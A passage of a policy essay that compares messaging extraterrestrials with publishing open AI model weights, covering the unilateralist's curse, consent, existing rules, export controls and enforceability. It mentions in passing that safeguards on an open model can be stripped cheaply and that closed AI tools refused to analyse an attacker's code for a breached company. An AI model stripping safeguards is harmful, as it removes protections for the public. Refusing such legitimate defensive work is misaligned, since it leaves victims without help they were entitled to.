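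If a permanent ban on all open weights meant that nobody outside a few companies or governments could ever have a powerful model of their own, lasting control by those few would become a much more credible fear. Both allowing open weights and banning them could then have unacceptable outcomes, and maximin would only help people who could say which outcome was worse. Most developers don't face a choice that stark, because they can keep one dangerous model on their servers, give outside researchers access to it, and go on publishing weaker ones.

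## May one sender decide for everyone?

Rules such as maximin are designed for a single decision-maker. But several groups could message extraterrestrials, and several companies could release the weights of a powerful model, and they won't all reach the same conclusion. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

When many well-meaning people consider doing something harmful, whoever does it has probably underestimated the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), and compare it to the winner's curse in auctions. If ten companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, the one that most overestimates the oil will probably win and pay too much.

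In one of their examples, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

An example closer to open weights comes from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing it was a mistake.

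### Five estimates of one bad idea

In their model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act would do more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly gets a positive estimate for a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if their error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. At least one actor goes ahead 58% of the time when there are five actors, and 82% of the time when there are ten.

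Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless, and their errors average out to zero. But only the highest estimate matters, and as the group grows, it gets further above the truth even though the average gets closer.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. The table compares four rules for five actors with the same errors, and adds a beneficial act with a true value of +1.

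| Rule | Chance the harmful act goes ahead | Chance the beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone may veto | Almost 0% | 42% |

Majority voting works well here because one extreme estimate can't swing the result, but it depends on the actors' errors being independent. If five developers rely on the same flawed test, they may all make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, five actors would be no more dangerous than one, but a vote wouldn't help because they would all vote the same way.

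### Ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse.

The obvious first step is to share evidence and talk. This can be slow, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. If a developer discovers that its model can help design a weapon, it can't safely send the details to every competitor. And people still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

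Actors can also raise their own standards without talking to anyone. Suppose the values of possible acts follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, like the errors. The best rule for four actors is then for each to go ahead only if its own estimate is above 1. If they all follow this rule, an act with a true value of −1 happens about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while an act with a true value of +1 happens 94% of the time.

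*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational people would make this kind of correction anyway. Suppose five researchers each have an impression of whether publishing a paper would do good, and each impression is right 70% of the time. If one of them has a favorable impression, that researcher's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, which means the other four all had unfavorable impressions. In that case, the chance that publication would do good is only about 7%, assuming even odds to begin with.

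The same reasoning undermines a common excuse for releasing a model, that somebody else will soon release one like it. The decision does matter less if that's true. But if nobody else is about to release one, the reason may be that other developers with similar models judged it too risky, and that is when the decision matters most. They may also have held back for commercial reasons, in which case their restraint is weaker evidence of danger.

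Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably, so they also suggest that actors go along with the group even if they still disagree with it. Actors could follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or ask themselves how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

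Steven Dick, a former NASA chief historian, proposed a similar process for METI at a 2017 workshop run by METI International. It would rate each transmission by factors such as signal strength, distance and whether the target planets show signs of life. About 140 people attended Asilomar, and Dick estimated the whole SETI and METI community at a few dozen, so gathering them should be easier. Brin says in *Shouting At the Cosmos* that his group of critics has never objected to METI itself, only to METI without consultation.

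Deciding who should vote is harder. People who think an act is a bad idea tend not to acquire the means to do it, so a vote among those who can act will favor going ahead. A vote among owners of interstellar transmitters, for example, would leave out astronomers who never built one because they thought messaging was unwise. Letting someone vote who intends to go ahead whatever the result also seems unfair to those who have agreed to be bound by it.

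### Does one sender suffice?

Bostrom and colleagues don't include METI or AI among their examples, so applying their model to both is an inference. METI does have willing senders. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, said that 98% of astronomers and SETI researchers think METI is potentially dangerous and a bad idea, according to NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens*. That figure sounds more like a guess than a survey result. But even if he is right, 2% disagree, and any one of them with a transmitter could send a message.

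The main obstacle for that researcher would be getting access to a transmitter. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, find no significant restrictions on METI beyond a general lack of government money. The writer Keith Cooper notes in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) that few transmitters other than Arecibo and military radar are powerful enough. Arecibo's telescope collapsed in 2020.

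But the brief, weak messages that one sender can manage will probably go unheard. A program long enough to succeed would need each new generation of operators and funders to continue it. Any of them could stop it, so a long program is more like an act that anyone may veto. The unilateralist's curse therefore mostly affects the messages least likely to be heard, although a single strong pulse could still reach somebody.

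Vakoch points out that if astronomers detected an alien signal, nobody could prevent a "cacophony of responses from Earth", and he argues that everyone involved in SETI is therefore already endorsing transmission. The number of willing senders would jump after a detection, which is a good reason to agree on rules beforehand but doesn't give any one team the right to start transmitting now.

For open weights, one developer's release is enough to decide for everyone. Özcan and colleagues find no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly, so developers mostly decide for themselves. If ten of them could each publish a model whose release had a true value of −1, and their errors were like those in the example, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would publish.

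Individuals can also release what a company has tried to restrict. Meta tried to restrict LLaMA, but one person with access was enough to leak it. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes a similar case. Google researchers published a technique for imitating artistic styles but withheld the code because people might misuse it. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique using Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, and released the result to everyone.

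### When the actors are rivals

The model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to get it. This is roughly true of METI, which is rare and privately funded. But some governments might have selfish reasons to make contact. Wisian and Traphagan have warned that countries could fight over a monopoly on talking to aliens. Wright and colleagues reply that a useful monopoly would require nine conditions to hold at once. For example, the signal would have to be strong enough to carry a lot of information but so weak that only the largest telescopes could pick it up. A government could still start a conflict if it wrongly believed a monopoly was possible.

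AI developers have much more to gain for themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that companies and nations have incentives to train AI systems that favor their own interests over other people's. Companies' positions on open weights also often suit their businesses. Nvidia's chief executive led a July 2026 letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Either company could still be right. But the letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), bases its case partly on American leadership, and a release could help the United States compete while making the world as a whole worse off.

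Deferring to other developers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model does 1 unit of harm to the world, but each developer expects to gain 2 units of profit or prestige from such releases. If developers count both the harm and their own gain, their estimates will average +1, and a majority of five will approve the harmful release 97% of the time. More accurate estimates would make this worse, because developers who made no errors would approve it every time. To avoid this, a vote would have to include people who bear the risk without sharing the profit.

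The model becomes useful again where rivals' interests overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues on Anthropic's website that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too. A single actor can also do a lot of good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if one state found and shared ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, other states would probably adopt them.

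### Mavericks and committees

People who act alone have often been right. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, as examples. It argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would mostly slow progress.

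Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, but they also accept that the curse may have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. They suspect that scientists are now less deferential, which would make the curse more dangerous.

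This objection is a better defense of METI than of releasing frontier weights, because it depends on how much already holds people back. METI senders face disapproval from many colleagues, have little money and struggle to find transmitters. Developers of open models are in nearly the opposite position, because publishing a strong model can bring them users, prestige and an advantage over rivals.

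The essay adds that altruists acting alone are at most a minor problem with weapons technology, because people widely understand the potential harms. That may be true of nerve gas, but it's less convincing for a new AI model, because even its developer may not know everything it can do.

Too much consultation has its own risks. Cooper reports Seth Shostak's suggestion that any meeting about METI's dangers will inevitably oppose transmitting, since nobody knows how aliens will behave and there will always be some risk. Cooper thinks this is probably right, but asks whether he wants humanity to be "forever shackled by fear". A committee of ten that had to be unanimous would block the beneficial act in the example 82% of the time. A majority vote would avoid most of these mistakes, so people can support consultation without giving every participant a veto.

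### Asking the people at risk

A group that estimates a risk perfectly may still have no right to impose it on everyone else. As a SETI scientist who opposes transmitting put it in HuffPost, "Nobody elected us." The first high-powered message to another world, sent from Crimea in November 1962, consisted of the words "MIR", "LENIN" and "USSR" in Morse code. Probably few people outside the Soviet Union would have chosen Lenin to represent them. The message was aimed at Venus, but according to Nautilus it is now on its way to a star about 2,100 light years away.

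An AI developer doesn't claim to speak for humanity, so that part of the objection doesn't carry over. But the developer may still expose people to danger without asking them. In *METI or REGRETTI* (2020), the philosopher Kelly Smith argues that the central ethical question about METI is whether the people exposed to the risk agree to it, and that we can't answer that question by estimating the risk.

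Smith had made a similar case at the 2017 METI International workshop, arguing that the chance of a message leading to the extermination of all life may be tiny but isn't zero, and that science can't determine how large a chance is acceptable. We don't let doctors decide alone which risks their patients should take, so scientists shouldn't decide alone for humanity. Smith concluded that METI would need "something like the informed consent of humanity", but admitted that nobody could obtain this perfectly.

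Taken literally, this would give everyone on Earth a veto. If one person in a million objected, about 8,000 people would object. Any one person's refusal would prevent METI for everyone, whereas a patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent others from having it.

Ordinary technologies would fail a literal test too. Planes occasionally crash into houses, and airlines don't ask permission from everyone who lives under a flight path. We accept this partly because the damage is limited and most people benefit from air travel, at least indirectly. Governments also regulate airlines, voters can replace those governments, and victims can go to court.

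These protections fail for the worst outcome of METI, because nobody would be left to compensate. They work reasonably well for most AI models, so the consent argument is no stronger against releasing a small, harmless model than against releasing ordinary software. They fail for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the damage could far exceed what the developer could pay, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker used.

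A more practical version of consent would rely on representatives. *Democratising AI* discusses panels chosen by lot to mirror the population of a region or the whole world, which hear from experts before deciding. The aim is a decision that people accept as fair even if they disagree with it. Such a panel could approve a beacon or a release, so requiring its agreement wouldn't amount to a ban. Smith's own 2020 proposal was weaker. Experts from many fields would develop best practices and put them into non-binding rules, known as soft law. That might restrain senders, but it wouldn't get anyone's agreement.

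### People who can't answer yet

No panel can include people who haven't been born. In *The Morality of Interstellar Messaging*, DeMarines and Haramia (2020) argue that we shouldn't be reckless with the welfare of future people, who can't speak for themselves, and call for an accountable global body to make and enforce rules for messaging. This concern is especially strong for METI because replies would take so long that most of the people they affect may not have been born yet. Misuse of a model could begin the day its weights are released, so many of its victims would be people who could have been consulted beforehand.

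Future people can't consent to silence or closed weights any more than they can consent to a message or a release. But if we hold back, they can usually still decide to send or publish. That gives us some reason to leave the choice to them, unless delay would do them serious harm.

DeMarines and Haramia also argue that METI's supporters are irrational if they intend a benefit and foresee harm from the same effect. This seems too strong, because a surgeon can intend to cure a patient while knowing that the operation might kill them. The choice to operate should depend on whether the possible benefit justifies the risk and whether the patient agreed to it.

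### Having a copy and having a say

Anyone can use, inspect or ignore a published model, whereas people on Earth can't do anything with a METI message once it has left. This difference matters a lot for risks to the users themselves, because somebody who downloads a model knowing it may give bad advice has accepted that risk in roughly the way Smith wants.

Declining to use a model doesn't protect a bystander from an infection that somebody else used it to create. Being able to inspect the weights doesn't help most people much either, because few have the skills and equipment, and they can only do so after the model's release.

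Access to a model's weights can still make the risk fairer. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that an AI can truly be the user's property only if its weights are open. If people who bear a model's risks can also own a copy and use it to defend themselves, the arrangement is more like air travel, where the people at risk also benefit, than like a factory that pollutes a town where nobody works for it or buys its products. But the benefits go mainly to people with good computers, and people without them may bear just as much risk.

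Releasing a model also doesn't give other people a say in whether to release it. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, justified opening up the company's models by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology. But Stability AI was itself unelected when it decided to release them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that private labs probably shouldn't have sole control over such decisions, and that people can sometimes benefit from a model without having a copy. For example, if a drug-discovery model might also design poisons, a supervised team could use it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

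## What rules have been tried, and can they be enforced?

A vote or a citizens' panel can restrain senders and developers only if a rule requires them to accept the result. Astronomers have written rules about contact with extraterrestrials since the 1980s, but these are voluntary and mostly concern replies. Rules for open weights are newer, and companies and governments still disagree about whether there should be any.

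### Who may reply

In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a nongovernmental body, adopted a declaration that scientists who detect extraterrestrial intelligence should verify the signal, share the news and not reply until after international consultations. The academy's SETI committee prepared a supplementary draft about sending communications in 1995, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025).

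The 1995 draft would have given the United Nations a central role in deciding whether to send a message. It also asked governments not to cooperate with anyone who went ahead without consultation. Withholding cooperation might have worked, since governments own or fund most of the powerful transmitters, but the text remained a draft.

The committee later argued about whether its rules should cover messages sent before anyone had detected a signal. John Billingham and Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, wanted them to, and resigned in protest when they lost.

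The current rules are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (June 1, 2026). If astronomers confirm a signal, they should cooperate with consultations held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and "no reply should be sent" until those consultations reach an outcome. But a footnote excludes messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) as a "separate and distinct subject".

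Under the declaration, a team that detects a signal from Luyten's Star should wait for international consultation before replying, but a team that has detected nothing there could transmit without waiting. Every message since Arecibo has been unprompted, so the rule would not have applied to any of them.

The size of the risk doesn't easily justify this gap. Aliens who have deliberately signaled Earth may already know that somebody lives here, whereas an unprompted message could reach a civilization that had never noticed us. More likely, the gap exists because the committee could agree about replies but not about METI.

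Even the rule on replies is unfinished. The 1989 declaration left the procedures for consultation to a separate agreement, and 37 years later the new declaration does the same. Nobody has settled who would convene the consultations or what would count as an outcome. If the consultations never ended, researchers who followed the rule could never reply, but the rule would not stop anyone else with a transmitter from replying.

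The academy's press release, International Academy of Astronautics (2026), calls the rule the "No Reply" consensus and says more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. Garrett and colleagues report that the drafting group invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 version, but only 30 answered the main survey. Of the 27 who rated the draft, about 20 (over 70%) gave it at least 8 out of 10. Those who didn't respond may not have objected, but their silence isn't much evidence that they agreed.

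Garrett and colleagues also report that the group decided not to ask organizations or individuals to sign the declaration, which is supposed to express the shared responsibility of the whole field. That avoids the awkwardness of some institutions refusing, but it means nobody who replies early will have broken a promise.

### Ratings, pauses and power limits

The San Marino scale, which the astronomers Iván Almár and Paul Shuch developed in the 2000s, rates transmissions from 1 to 10 by adding two numbers. The first rises by one point for each tenfold increase in the signal's strength relative to the Sun's radio output at the same frequency. The second depends on the kind of transmission, from 1 for a signal with no message, such as radar, to 5 for a reply to extraterrestrials. The Arecibo message scores 8, with 5 points for strength and 3 for being aimed at chosen stars.

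The scale is a common way to describe a transmission, but it doesn't specify which scores should require permission. It also caps strength at 5 points, so a beacon ten thousand times as powerful as Arecibo would score no higher for strength than Arecibo did, even though the beacon is much more likely to reach somebody.

In February 2015, a group that included David Brin, Dan Werthimer and Elon Musk signed a statement calling for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sends another message. They wanted the decision to rest on a worldwide consensus. Taken literally, that would let any country or large group veto a message, even a beneficial one. Billingham and Benford propose a similar moratorium, but they tie it to a series of international meetings, which could at least finish.

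Steven Dick proposed a less ambitious consultation, modeled on Asilomar. According to the workshop abstracts from METI International, both sides agree that senders should consult others first, but they disagree about whom. Dick thought a board drawn from all sides of the debate, working with an established body such as the International Astronautical Federation, would be more practical than the United Nations. He credited Asilomar's success to breaking the problem into parts and setting guidelines for each kind of experiment according to its risk.

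The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the Asilomar biologists' research, so it could make its guidelines a condition of funding. METI has no comparable funder. Vakoch and others raise their own money, so a board could advise them but couldn't cut off their funding.

A limit on transmitter power could restrict the most consequential transmissions without anyone having to judge their content. A beacon with a range of more than 1,000 light years needs an effective power of over 10¹⁷ watts, far more than Arecibo had. A limit of 10¹⁵ watts would have allowed the Arecibo message and would still allow asteroid radar, but the beacon's builders would need permission before transmitting.

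The limit would need refinement because detectability also depends on bandwidth. The Lone Signal message, for example, had far more effective power than a television station's carrier wave but a much shorter range. Limiting power per hertz would solve this, but asteroid radar would then need an exemption because it sometimes concentrates all its power in a very narrow band.

### Each company for itself

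In most countries no law governs when a developer may publish a model's weights, and companies' decisions can look inconsistent. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody could tell because the two companies used no common test.

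Companies also change their minds about publishing weights for commercial reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Z.ai (Zhipu) kept its flagship model closed in 2024. After DeepSeek's success with R1, Z.ai realized that publishing weights could make it famous and still bring in paying customers. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells access to Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about revenue. A company that withholds weights to protect its revenue may publish them, regardless of the risk, as soon as that pays better.

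In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed replacing these ad hoc decisions with tiers of access. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could apply to download its weights through a verified-access program, much as they apply for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds. The proposal was reposted in February 2026.

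The middle tier is the weak point because anyone approved to download a model can leak it into the open tier, as happened with LLaMA. Sandboxes avoid this because users don't download the weights. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### The fight over a ban

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, arguing that Chinese companies had stolen from American ones through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Axios reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration,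 said that rules based on such warnings could entrench the largest companies.

The industry letter in support of open weights came out two days later. Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI and Google were not among the first, but Techdirt (2026) reports that they signed within days, after people noticed their absence.

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", according to the text from Microsoft. These positions are hard to reconcile, because by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm, people will have copied the model, and the new protections could apply only to later models.

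Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, although Anthropic didn't sign it. In his statement for Anthropic, he opposes a ban on open weights. He wants the United States instead to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

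Techdirt objects that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, cracking down on distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts Anthropic's cheaper competitors. That would be right if the tests were reliable and every developer had to take them. Neither is true yet, and American law can't easily force a company in Beijing to take them. Amodei also wants the crackdown to help stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States. But it would protect Anthropic's business too, so readers have reason to examine the company's argument more closely.

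Techdirt also complains that compulsory testing can turn into box-checking that only large companies can afford. Amodei points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Such an exemption would answer most of the complaint, although a small company that built a very capable model would still have to pay for testing.

Closed models have also failed defenders. The Next Web reports that after an attacker breached Hugging Face, closed American tools refused to analyze the attacker's code, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 actions. A ban on Chinese open weights would have removed a tool the victim needed. Giving vetted defenders access to a less restrictive hosted model might have helped just as much, but someone would have had to arrange that access before the attack.

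In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), an article for The Record, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

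The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The committee considers AI harder to remove, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

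These recommendations mostly protect users from the model. They make sense if the worry is a hidden backdoor or dependence on Beijing, since a government contractor will probably obey. They do little to protect the public from a hostile user. The chairs say that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars in computing, and restrictions on federal contractors won't stop a criminal from doing this.

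### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules for open models. Developers who publish a model under a free and open license, along with its weights and details of its architecture, don't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that regulators and business customers can otherwise demand. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

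A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand. This is sensible because the Act's strongest remedy, a European Commission request to withdraw or recall a model, suits hosted models better.

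China has encouraged open weights, partly because they help it cope with a shortage of chips. Cheung and Wang explain that outside developers improve the published models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Owning a copy also lets the government, banks and the military run a model offline, so a foreign company can't cut them off.

Chinese scholars still worry about releasing dangerous models, and several have proposed tiered rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University would require only a filing for basic models, require security assessments for frontier models, and in principle keep the most sensitive models closed. Huang Li would prohibit publishing weights that could help people work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. These are only proposals, but in July the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.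 The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

On October 16 the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but they would not cover foreigners' use of it through a website or app.

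The June order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took the opposite approach, with American officials treating foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. China's draft makes more sense if the aim is to control what can't be undone.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. The size of the shift depends on details the ministry has yet to settle. If a developer needs a license before it first publishes a restricted model, officials can stop the release. If uploading the file is enough to put it in the public domain, the exemption could leave the rule with little effect. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) cautions that observers have been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued.

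### What export controls can still do

In its last days in 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a license to export the weights of advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule later that year, two days before it was due to take effect. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights.

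By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) had described a new government framework as a de facto licensing system for models. The administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Once weights are public, controls on the file itself are close to useless. An essay in Just Security argues that enforcing them would mean checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model. That would end open access and still do little about misuse inside the United States. But Khawam argues that export controls can work after publication if governments apply them at chokepoints. Chips, data centers and money are candidates, because people still need them.

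Chips are the most promising target for controls, because a developer needs an enormous number of them to train the next model. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and that this put it two years behind. In tests, Chinese open models are only months behind, at least in hacking, so the shortage has held them back by much less than two years. Amodei attributes part of the difference to distillation. Chip controls can also backfire, since the shortage is one of China's reasons for publishing weights. Another Just Security essay concludes that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads.

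Rules could also be enforced through cloud companies, and Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability would mainly affect people who need to run a model at large scale. A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to deploy them at a threatening scale. But some attacks don't need large scale, as the low cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro's simulated attacks shows.

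Governments can also penalize the developer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. Z.ai is already on the list, but people everywhere can still download its models. Financial sanctions might hurt more because they could deter paying customers and investors. They would affect whether Z.ai can afford to make its next model, but not the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation.

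### Are weights speech?

American rules on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The closest precedent is a 2000 case about encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn from them the way a programmer learns from source code. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, which looks more like scientific communication than selling a machine.

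If courts treat weights as speech, requiring a license to publish them would be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which courts view with great suspicion. In other cases about licensing speech, the Supreme Court has required clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. An unpublished framework would be unlikely to meet the requirement for clear standards. Regulators also couldn't hold a model indefinitely while they learned more about its risks, but they could probably still require a short test with a deadline.

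A court order blocking publication can fail in practice. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb because of the danger to national security. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

The same law might protect METI more strongly than it protects weights. A greeting to extraterrestrials is plainly a message, even if nobody on Earth is its audience, so an American ban on METI could be challenged as a ban on speech. A limit on transmission power should be easier to defend, because it would apply regardless of content, whether the signal carried a Beatles song, a mathematics lesson or a blank tone. The government already licenses radio transmitters to prevent interference.

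### Who could break the rules

No source compares how enforceable the two kinds of rule would be, so the comparison here is an inference.

| | METI | Frontier open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A few groups with access to a powerful transmitter | A small number of developers, and anyone with a copy of their weights |
| Who owns the equipment | Mostly governments and research institutions | Mostly private companies, though anyone can upload a file |
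| Whether others would notice | Perhaps not, if the message is short | Immediately for a public release, but often not for a private or renamed copy |
| Motives for going ahead | Curiosity, publicity and hope of contact | Customers, prestige and national strategy |
| What one breach does | Usually very little | Gives everyone that model |

Rules for METI look easier to enforce, mostly because observatories decide who gets time on their transmitters. A government could make consultation a condition of an observatory's funding, without having to police individual astronomers. A private beacon would escape this kind of control, but it would cost over a billion dollars, take years to build and be very hard to hide.

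Short messages are easier to hide, because a tight beam pointed at the sky is difficult to notice from elsewhere on the ground. METI International announced its October 2017 message to Luyten's Star in November, weeks after sending it. But short messages are also the least likely to reach anyone, so a rule that failed to stop them would still achieve most of its purpose.

A government that wants to stop a release of model weights has to act before the upload. Training a frontier model takes months and a large data center, which officials can find and inspect, but publishing the weights takes only a few clicks. A public release is easy to detect, but detecting it helps only with punishing the developer. Fines might deter a company with offices and customers in the country that made the rule, but they won't deter a thief or a foreign developer whose own government wants the release.

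The commercial motives for releasing model weights are also much stronger than those for messaging extraterrestrials. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, and cited the shutdown as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reports. A Z.ai executive quoted by Cheung and Wang said that the company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there won't accept hosted access from a Chinese company.

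The more developers a rule has to bind, the more likely it is that at least one will break it. If each of ten developers has a 95% chance of keeping to a rule, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep to it is about 60%. With three developers, it is about 86%. This favors rules that apply only to the few most capable models, as the tiered proposals from Europe and China both do.

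One developer breaking a rule against releasing weights doesn't undo the rule completely, because that developer can publish only the models it has. If it is six months behind the frontier, the more advanced models stay closed, and defenders still have six months to use them to fix software. But everyone then has the released model, so other developers have less reason to withhold similar ones. Someone who breaks a moratorium on messaging extraterrestrials doesn't weaken other people's reasons to hold back, because the next astronomer's message is as risky as it was before.

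An agreement on frontier weights would have to include both the United States and China, and the two governments share some fears. China's Commerce Ministry said its October draft was partly meant to prevent misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. AsiaOne reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither commits anyone to withhold a model, but officials could use the dialogue to agree on a test that the most capable models must pass before release. Each side could then download the other's published models and repeat the test. Arms control negotiators rarely get this kind of verification, though a failed repeat test would come too late to stop that release.
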